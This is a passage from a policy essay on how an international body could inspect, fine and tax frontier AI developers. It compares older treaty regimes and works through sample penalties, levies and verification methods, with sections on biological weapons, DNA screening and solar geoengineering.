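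Faivre and Cen give three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harm, to share the gains, and to pay for oversight, which is the most relevant to a regulator. Taxes are also easier to pass in the United States, because the Senate can approve a budget bill by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But under these proposals the money would go to American needs, and none of the descriptions mentions an international body.

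A tax on AI's output could work across borders more easily. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies already charge many customers by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on those charges, paid to the government of the country where people use the model. If an American company sold $200 million of tokens to consumers in Kenya and the rate were 10%, Kenya would receive $20 million. Business customers would not pay the tax when they used AI to make something else.

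Under the plan, the cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's token count and report the tax due. If it could not verify the count, it would apply a standard rate for that kind of model, much like Sweden's rule for boilers without measuring equipment. Auditors would inspect the system only as a last resort. Models that customers run on their own machines are an unsolved problem.

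Revenue from this tax, like that from the American taxes, would go to national treasuries. Irwin and colleagues want it mainly to replace income tax lost to automation and to give poorer countries a share of the gains. An international regulator would receive money only if governments agreed to pass on a percentage. A token tax would still suit MIRI's treaty better than a tax on training. The treaty would end most large training runs, and with them most of the revenue from a training tax, but people could go on using existing models and paying tax on that use. A regulator funded this way would have a financial interest in heavy use of AI, a milder form of the conflict of interest that the International Seabed Authority has over mining.

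Irwin and colleagues also consider the objection that the leading AI powers could veto the tax. The American campaign against the shipping levy suggests this is a serious problem, even for a tax that each country collects at home.

### Where governments stand

No treaty in force gives an international body outside the EU the power to inspect, fine or tax AI developers. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which the United States signed under President Biden. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence, and governments can choose how to apply its principles to private companies.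 Governments report their actions to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding joint call for international action on AI. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a separate non-binding appeal for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight.

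The Trump administration opposes giving international bodies control over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. This opposition rules out both versions of MIRI's treaty for now. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. The opposition is also a serious obstacle to the milder designs, because Belfield's agency depends on American export controls and the conditional treaty requires American laboratories to submit to its audits.

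## The cases compared, with a worked penalty and levy

None of the bodies proposed for AI exists, so the best evidence of how one might perform comes from older regimes. The table's last column gives the breach that tested each regime hardest.

| Regime | Who is bound | Who inspects | Who punishes | Who collects a levy | What a member loses by leaving | Hardest breach and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
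| Nuclear safeguards | States | IAEA | UN Security Council | Nobody | Most nuclear imports | North Korea left and tested a bomb |
| Chemical weapons | States | OPCW | Members suspend rights; national courts punish firms | Nobody | Trade in listed chemicals | Syria kept attacking and lost its vote |
| International Court of Justice | States that consent | Nobody | Security Council, which never has | Nobody | Nothing | The United States never paid Nicaragua |
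| World Trade Organization | States | Nobody | The injured state, through tariffs | Nobody | Low tariffs abroad | Aircraft subsidies, with a truce after almost 17 years |
| International Criminal Court | Individuals | Its prosecutors | The court, after national police make an arrest | Nobody | Little, and past crimes stay covered | Vladimir Putin is still free |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised states | UN expert teams | Enforcement Branch | A UN fund, from project credits | Nothing | Canada left without a penalty |
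| EU carbon market | Firms | Private verifiers, national officials | National authorities | National governments | The single market | Foreign airlines resisted and the EU retreated |
| Ozone treaty | States | Nobody | Meeting of the parties | Nobody | Trade in controlled chemicals | CFC-11 from China fell after exposure, with no penalty |
| Financial blacklist (FATF) | Nearly all countries, though not legally | Officials from other governments | Banks and their regulators | Nobody | A say in the lists, but not the risk of being on them | Iran is still on the black list |
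| Oil spill funds | Oil importers | Governments report tonnages | National courts | The fund | Cover for large spills | Missing reports, so the fund withholds money from public bodies |
| Seabed mining | States and contractors | The Authority | The Authority, subject to its court | The Authority, once mining starts | The right to sponsor a mine | The Metals Company sought American permits; inquiry unfinished |
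| EU law | Firms and states | The Commission | The Commission for firms, judges for states | The Commission, on coal and steel until the 1990s | The single market, subsidies, free movement | Hungary let a fine of €1 million a day mount up |

### Who holds the money during an appeal

Regulators usually collect penalties from firms in countries with working courts. Nearly all cartel members, power stations and oil importers pay. Ireland's data protection regulator is an exception. It supervises Meta, TikTok and other companies with European headquarters in Dublin, and has fined organisations just over €4 billion. By April 2026 it had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*. A single fine on Meta accounted for €17 million of that.

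Irish courts work well enough, but under Irish law a fine is payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the case ends. WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021 was still under appeal in April 2026.

The European Commission fines some of the same companies, but under the EU's *Financial Regulation* it holds the money or a guarantee while they appeal. Google fought for years against a fine over its Android phone software, which the General Court set at €4.125 billion in 2022. Google has since lost its final appeal, and the delay did not put the money at risk.

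Collecting fines early costs the regulator money if it later loses in court. *Airlines, others received millions of euros in EU fine interest settlements* (Comte, 2025) reports that the Commission paid nine companies €53.6 million in the first five months of 2025 to settle claims over fines that courts had cancelled or reduced. That sum is small compared with the billions that Ireland has yet to collect.

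Enforcement can also miss small firms. Shipping companies together surrendered nearly all the carbon allowances they owed for 2024, but Carbon Pulse's *Lost at sea* (2025) reports that over 11% of ship operators failed to comply, more than triple the rate among other emitters. The defaulters were presumably small emitters, since they barely affected the total.

Governments also pay if the regulator already holds money they are owed, as when the Commission reduced EU payments to Poland. Access to the offender's money seems to matter more than whether the offender is a firm or a state.

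### Exclusion that cuts both ways

In both regimes where exclusion worked, members controlled a scarce good. Ozone treaty members controlled CFCs and their substitutes, and FATF members controlled access to dollar banking. The EU's control of its airports was not enough in 2012, because China could withhold orders from Airbus. Exclusion works best when the target has nothing comparable to withhold in return.

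It also fails if the offender values the breach more than the benefit. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite losing most of its trade. Syria's government managed without a vote in the chemical weapons organisation from 2021 until the government fell in December 2024. The organisation's Executive Council backed restoring Syria's rights only in July 2026, on a proposal co-sponsored by 66 states, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

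Some economists doubt that the financial blacklist does much harm. If they are right, a regulator can sometimes rely on governments' belief that a good is scarce, even when it is not.

### When a powerful state gives way

Powerful states have mostly avoided punishment. The United States vetoed the resolution on Nicaragua, blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court until it had no judges, and helped to stop the shipping levy. Russia shielded Syria.

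The best example of a powerful state giving way is the United States lifting its steel tariffs in 2003. President George W. Bush had put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel in March 2002. After the WTO's judges ruled against him in November 2003, the EU prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state he needed to win the following year. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December. American steelmakers had still received 21 months of protection, and the EU's threat was serious only because the European economy was about as large as the American one.

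Smaller states can impose milder penalties by voting together. Russia has failed three times in a row to win a seat on the chemical weapons organisation's Executive Council, most recently for 2026–2028, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028* reports. Russia loses some influence over inspections without the seat, but that loss would not persuade a government to give up a weapon it wanted.

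### Debts that survive an exit

A state that can leave a treaty will not accept a penalty heavier than the cost of leaving. If *L* is that cost, the deterrence condition becomes

*p* × (the smaller of *F* and *L*) > *G*

Leaving the Kyoto Protocol cost Canada almost nothing, so the protocol's penalty had almost no force against it.

Treaty drafters can prevent this by making obligations outlast membership. Britain left the EU in January 2020, but the withdrawal agreement kept the EU court's jurisdiction over older cases. By early 2023 Britain had paid the EU about £2.3 billion, including interest, over customs duties it had failed to collect on Chinese clothes and shoes. Britain also wanted decent relations with its largest market, a motive North Korea lacked. A similar rule allowed Rodrigo Duterte's arrest six years after he took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court. FATF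 needs such a rule less because it can list both members and non-members.

### Did the successful regimes have easier problems?

Governments may accept strict enforcement mainly where they expect to comply anyway. If so, we could learn little from the successful regimes about a regulator of frontier AI, which would ask companies and governments to give up something they badly want.

Downs and colleagues made this argument about the ozone treaty. They cited the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the treaty codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make. Most of the cuts up to then had come before ratification. The argument is persuasive for the treaty's first years, when it required only a 50% cut in CFCs, but less so for the complete ban that followed. It also applies to the oil spill funds, which charge refineries pennies per tonne, and to the EU carbon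 market when it had far too many allowances.

Comparing different rules applied to much the same problem is a fairer test. The Irish regulator and the Commission fine some of the same technology companies, in countries with reliable courts, and much of the difference in what they collect is due to the rule on appeals. The EU's airline charge was the same per tonne on all flights but stayed in force only on those within Europe, so the price cannot be the reason it failed on the others.

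Cartels are hard to deter because their members gain a great deal and hide what they do. The Commission collects its fines, but companies still form cartels. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal estimated in 2008 that a European cartel had about a 13% chance of being detected in any given year. The true figure is probably lower, because they could study only the cartels that officials had found. A regulator can therefore be very good at collecting penalties and still deter too little.

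The carbon market is about to become a harder test of enforcement. Emissions are about half their 2005 level but fell by only 1.3% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. They would have to fall by roughly 5% a year to reach the 2030 target of a 62% cut. The Commission says the system is on track. If it is, more firms will soon face expensive cuts, and their compliance will be better evidence than the record so far.

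### A fine on a frontier developer

Anthropic is a convenient example for sizing a penalty, because it published its accounts this autumn in preparation for a stock market listing. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. With the same 3% cap as the EU's AI Act, an international body could impose a fine of

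0.03 × $68 billion ≈ $2 billion

If the regulator detected half of all breaches and always imposed the full fine on those it detected, the expected penalty would be about $1 billion, which is five or six days of revenue for Anthropic. The fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 billion to the company.

| Fine as a share of revenue | Amount | Largest gain deterred if detection is 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
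| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 10%, the cap in EU competition law | $6.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 30% | $20.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $10.2 billion | $18.4 billion |

Better inspection deters as much as a heavier fine. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% multiplies the deterrent by five at every rate of fine, without threatening anyone's solvency.

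The gain from cutting corners could be much larger than most of these figures. Several media outlets reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). A shortcut that raised its value by 1% would be worth at least $15 billion to its owners. If the chance of detection were 10%, deterring that shortcut would take a fine of at least $150 billion, which is more than the $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

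The AI Act's cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year, which works badly for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That implies about $2.6 billion for the same months of 2025, and probably no more than about $7 billion for the whole year. A 3% fine imposed in 2026 would then be at most about $200 million, a tenth of the figure above. A regulator of AI companies should base its fines on the latest quarter.

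### Losing chips or customers instead

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. Suppose it would have grown by 47% again the next quarter, but a regulator stopped its supply of new chips and revenue stayed flat. The company would lose about $8 billion in sales, four times the 3% fine. At its adjusted operating margin of 15%, it would lose about $1.2 billion in profit, which is less than the fine, though it would also lose customers to rivals that still had chips. AP reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, so it evidently expects a great deal from the extra capacity.

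Another advantage of a chip freeze over a fine is that it reduces the computing power a company has for training. A company that has paid a fine can go on training the model that caused the trouble. However, only the governments that control the chip suppliers could carry out a freeze.

How much a company loses by being excluded from a market depends on the market's size. If the body's member countries accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's sales, a year's ban would cost the company $13.6 billion in revenue. At the same 15% margin, that is about $2 billion in profit, the same as the fine. Businesses in the member countries would also lose a tool they rely on, and would soon complain to their governments.

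### A levy on AI investment

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists the big technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together that is $740 billion. This is the top of the range, since the companies' own forecasts add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. A levy of 0.1% would raise

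0.001 × $740 billion = $740 million a year

Amazon's share would be $220 million. On an AI chip that costs $30,000, the levy would come to $30.

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates cost less than this. The figures below come from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and the OPCW's budget decision (2025), converted at $1.15 to the euro.

| | 2026 regular budget | Of which verification |
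| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | €442.1 million ($508 million) | €171.4 million ($197 million) |
| OPCW | €82.9 million ($95 million) | €33.2 million ($38 million) |
| Both | €525.0 million ($604 million) | €204.6 million ($235 million) |

The levy would more than cover the budgets of both the IAEA and the OPCW, or pay for their verification work three times over. It would also be less exposed to governments that pay late. The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The OPCW had 32 members in arrears when it adopted its budget, which pays for 210 industrial inspections in 2026.

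A levy would also grow with the industry. The IAEA's members froze its budget for 2026 in cash terms, although IAEA planners expected more work. The four technology companies raised their investment forecasts by at least $80 billion between January and October, which would have added $80 million to the levy. If investment collapsed, the levy's income would fall with it, but existing data centres would still need inspecting, so the body would need a reserve.

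Capital spending is a convenient base for a levy, but it includes Amazon's warehouses, and a company could avoid paying by renting its computing power from someone else. A charge on each advanced chip would be harder to avoid because so few companies make them. The Kyoto Protocol set a modest precedent for an international levy of this kind. A UN fund received 2% of the credits from most of the protocol's projects in developing countries and sold them, raising roughly $200 million to help poor countries adapt to climate change.

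### If American firms stay outside

All four companies are American, and so is SpaceX, which planned to invest up to another $88 billion. If the United States stayed out and shielded its companies, the levy on them would fall from $740 million to nothing. Each $100 billion that companies from member countries invested would raise $100 million, roughly the cost of running the OPCW.

Members could still charge American companies for what they build on members' territory. If a tenth of the $740 billion went into data centres there, the levy would raise $74 million. Raising the rate to 1% would bring the income back to $740 million, but would also give companies a reason to build elsewhere.

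A chip freeze would be very hard to carry out against American companies, because Nvidia is American and the other countries with key chip suppliers rely on American military protection.

Fines would still work up to a limit that depends on how much profit a company makes in the members' markets. In the example above, members account for a fifth of Anthropic's sales and about $2 billion of its yearly profit. A single 3% fine would take one year of that profit, and the company would probably pay it to keep its customers there. A 10% fine would take more than three years' worth, and Anthropic might prefer to leave those markets.

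## Where the enforcement records carry over poorly to new technologies

Regulators of uranium, CFCs and carbon dioxide know most of what they need once they know how much of the substance someone holds or releases. An AI model, a virus and a plan to cool the planet are harder to reduce to a quantity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the field, and that governments don't agree about AI's danger the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

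Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI. This supports studying the IAEA but not copying it. Hatz also cites Mauricio Baker's bolder 2023 argument that verifying compliance with AI rules could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments focus on chips and prepare early.

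### What inspectors can count

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips in a known data centre almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of count as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the building as feasible within two.

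Chips are harder to track on their way to the data centre than nuclear material, because they emit no radiation that border guards can detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, over 300 times the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

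Even a complete count of chips would not show what they were used for. Power use and heat reveal a large data centre, but a climate simulation can look much like AI training from outside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to hide something, or published error rates for detecting training from power use.

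Ansari reviewed 20 hardware checks and controls and sorted them by readiness.

| Readiness | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Usable now | Site inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Locating a chip by timing its replies, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, remote off-switches |
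| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it |

Apart from site inspections, most of what a treaty body would need is in the lower half of the table. Meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work started now, they would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking, which lets a few governments insist on such features, to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036, so there is almost no room for delay.

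The meters could be breakable as long as tampering left traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A government with a good laboratory could tamper with one chip, but Ansari considers it impractical to tamper with thousands. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, have the fullest answer to the problem of hidden data centres. They describe six layers of checks. One is built into the chips, and two use devices outside them, which read the traffic between chips or measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is

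1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, and on the same assumption they would give 66%. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until much more research is done. The layers are also less independent than assumed here, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

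### Sixty years of arms control inspections

Some of the best evidence on who should inspect comes from an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) uses the database to compare bilateral and multilateral treaties.

In two-state treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many states used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Organisations relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses protecting spy satellites and similar national surveillance from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-state treaties.

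Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, and they propose one with three layers. The first is constant monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with data that companies volunteer. The second is on-site inspection, either routine or in response to something unusual. The third is a challenge inspection triggered automatically by an unusual pattern of computing, so that no government would have to accuse another.

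The automatic trigger is the best part of this design, and Kyoto's automatic referrals are a precedent for it. But it depends on reliable detection, and because the error rates are unknown, inspectors might spend their time on false alarms, such as investigating weather forecasters. The Uppsala figures, which came from a two-day research event, describe what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't measure how often inspectors caught violators. More than half of the multilateral treaties did not use an organisation's inspectors.

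### Fewer chips and more copies

Limits on computing power weaken as training requires less of it. Ansari also describes several ways to get more ability from the same amount of training computation, none of which a limit on training reliably catches. A developer can adapt an existing model with less than 1% of the computing power it took to train, teach a small model to imitate a large one, or let a finished model use more computing power on each answer.

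Developers may also stop needing large buildings. The chips in a training run normally exchange updates constantly, so companies put them side by side. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), newer methods often cut this traffic by a factor of up to 500. A link that had to carry 100 gigabits a second would then have to carry only 0.2, which many home connections can manage. Volunteers have already pooled hardware on a large scale. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak.

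A developer could also divide a training run among cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, could in theory have appeared to be 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. None of the companies would see the whole run unless they shared their records.

But a training run spread across many sites still needs chips that someone has to buy. A register that tracks chips from the factory would cover them whether they were in one data centre or a thousand small sites. The leading companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on giant data centres, which they probably wouldn't do if scattered chips worked as well. This argument holds as long as dangerous models need more chips than a buyer can collect unnoticed.

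Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, no regulator can get them back, because the weights are a file that others can copy. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of such models on ordinary computers. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Copies of a model can multiply after a ban, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades but gradually diminish. The European Commission's power to recall a model would therefore achieve little after publication, so controls have to come earlier.

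### Deciding what is dangerous

Sarin has almost no peaceful use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas in the past they could check whether a substance was present. This overstates the difference a little, since nuclear and chemical inspectors deal with dual-use materials every day. But they have physical signs to go by, such as uranium enriched far beyond what a power station needs, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Baker and colleagues accept that proving a model scored below a set limit on a test would not prove that the limit was right.

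Any limit would also need frequent revision. Inspection procedures from 1997 still mostly suit chemical weapons, whereas AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. If that continued, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would, in two years, be a sixteenth of the size of the largest run. The ozone treaty handles this problem well by letting its parties tighten existing limits by vote, without another round of ratification. Giving an AI body the same power would require more trust from governments, though, because each revision could affect their most valuable companies.

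Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experience because it makes its inspectors leave after seven years. Higher pay could solve much of this. Paying a hundred inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, slightly more than the OPCW's whole budget but less than a seventh of what a 0.1% levy on the largest technology companies' investment would raise. Governments would probably refuse to fund such salaries through subscriptions, so a levy matters more for AI than it did for chemicals.

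Trade secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical plant inspections, where the company can cover whatever the inspectors don't need to see. In AI, the model they need to test is the secret, and a thief could carry it away on a few disks. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors run their tests inside small computing clusters that both sides have vetted and physically secured. Only the results would leave the cluster. This would be an excellent solution if it worked, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

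### Two rivals, and harm that comes before the fine

The United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters in 2025 and China about 15%, according to figures in Gomes. This concentration makes inspection simpler but penalties much harder, because no outsider could do either country enough economic damage to make it give up a technology it considered decisive.

Two rivals can still inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither country could fine the other, but each complied because the other could resume building missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI agreement could work this way, but only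 if both governments thought they would be worse off without it. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that no similar understanding exists for AI.

Another weakness of fines is that they come after the harm. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety rules set in advance work better than liability afterwards when the harm could exceed everything the offender owns. A company whose model helped someone start a pandemic could not pay for the damage. The condition *p* × *F* > *G*, which requires the expected fine to exceed the gain from breaking the rules, also leaves out the harm done when a company breaks them anyway. That omission is tolerable when the offence is price fixing, but not when it could cause a catastrophe.

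Regulators of nuclear power stations deal with this by making the operator prove that a plant is safe enough before it starts up. Hatz describes proposals to put the same burden on AI developers. An AI regulator would then rely mainly on refusing permission, and would fine companies that went ahead without it. The regulator would sometimes stop harmless models, because nobody can yet test for every danger.

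### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General reminded the treaty's members that it provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

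Nuclear accounting would not work for biological weapons. A shortfall of 3 kg of uranium is meaningful to an inspector, but microbes multiply, so a state could destroy almost its entire stock and regrow it from what was left. A weapons laboratory can also be small, and much of its equipment is the same as a vaccine maker's.

Inspection can still work, however. UN inspectors had sweeping rights in Iraq after the Gulf War, but they took four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. Site visits had missed this, and the breakthrough came from suppliers' trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use.

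Governments began negotiating a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

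The Americans had a point about detection, because a few visits to declared laboratories would probably not have exposed a programme like the Soviet one. But visits would have made it riskier to use a declared laboratory as cover, and members have lacked even that deterrent for a quarter of a century.

A new working group, which has compliance and verification among its seven subjects, is due to report to a review conference in 2027. It had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates made some progress on a body to follow developments in science, but they were far apart on exports. Some governments want easier access to materials and expertise, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December.

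### Screening orders for DNA

Since inspectors cannot watch every laboratory, some specialists prefer to monitor the suppliers. Many biologists order custom-made DNA from specialised companies, which can check who the customer is and whether the order resembles something dangerous. Some companies have done both voluntarily for years.

Under a policy the United States adopted on 5 November 2026, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to enforce it without a matching budget. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins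 University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

The U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close that gap using existing text. Abroad, the pull of the American market may partly substitute for a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, much as banks follow the financial blacklist to keep their access to dollars. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

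*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these were independent, about 72% of suppliers would do both. Monrad and colleagues also want public information to stay vague enough that a criminal cannot tell which suppliers are careless. That conflicts with the usual way of enforcing standards, which is to publish names, as the financial blacklist does. A biological regulator would have to punish weak suppliers quietly, for instance by withdrawing their right to sell to publicly funded laboratories.

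AI also makes screening harder, because people can use biological design tools to get around it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a countermeasure from Google DeepMind, which has shown that a design tool can put a hidden mark in the proteins it creates without impairing their function. The mark helps only if the makers of such tools use it. Screening is a promising control on individuals and small groups, but it does little about governments, which can make their own DNA, so the problem of secret state programmes is unchanged since 2001.

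### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. In the most discussed method, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, roughly as a large volcanic eruption does. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that climate models show temperatures could start to fall within months. But the cooling would be uneven, and the models differ on whether some regions would get more rain or less.

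Nobody could hide a large-scale programme of stratospheric aerosol injection. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that halving the rate of warming would take about 4,000 flights in the first year and 60,000 a year by the fifteenth, in aircraft that nobody has yet built. Satellites would also detect the particles. Small tests are easier to hide. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the government found out because the company told journalists.

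Smith and Wagner put the average cost of geoengineering with aircraft at about $2.25 billion a year, which dozens of governments could afford. A billionaire would need more than money, because someone has to develop the aircraft, keep bases open and keep flying for decades while other governments object. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. A large state, or a smaller one with a powerful ally, is a more realistic worry.

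Such a state might have a strong motive. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a UN forecast that warming could peak at between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. Suppose a heatwave killed many thousands of people in a country of several hundred million, and the country began spraying. The chance of detection, *p*, would be close to 1, so deterrence would depend on whether the penalty exceeded what the country expected to gain. Its government might consider sanctions minor compared with that gain.

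Most environmental treaties require persuading countries to pay for something they would rather leave to others. But with solar geoengineering, the country that wants the most cooling can afford to provide it alone, and every other country has to live with the result. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem. Excluding that country from trade would hurt it but would not remove the particles it had already put into the atmosphere.

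A forced stop could also do harm. If spraying had hidden a large amount of warming for decades and then ended suddenly, most of that warming would return within a decade or two. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a sudden stop is less likely than people fear, because other countries would have time to take over the flights. If they are right, a threat to shut a programme down is even less believable, because the states making it might have to keep the programme going themselves.

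Compensation would be difficult too, because if the monsoon failed in a neighbouring country, nobody could say with confidence whether the spraying had caused it. Governments have not agreed even on first steps, and two draft resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly failed. The best time for restraint is probably before the first flight, while the aircraft are still in development and a government has not yet staked its reputation on them.

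### Three technologies and three powers

The table assumes a treaty body with many members but no authority over states that refuse to join.

| | Inspection power | Penalty power | Levy power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI | **Fairly good** for large data centres, where inspectors can count chips. Poor for small projects and copied models. | **Mixed.** Companies will pay fines to keep valuable markets, but nobody can force the United States or China to comply. | **Good** if the United States joins, because a few companies buy most of the chips. Poor if it does not. |
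| Synthetic biology | **Poor** for laboratories, which are small and look alike. Better for DNA suppliers, which keep records of their orders. | **Mixed.** Suppliers fear losing customers, but a state with a secret programme doesn't need them. | **Poor.** A charge on DNA orders would give buyers a reason to use suppliers outside the system. |
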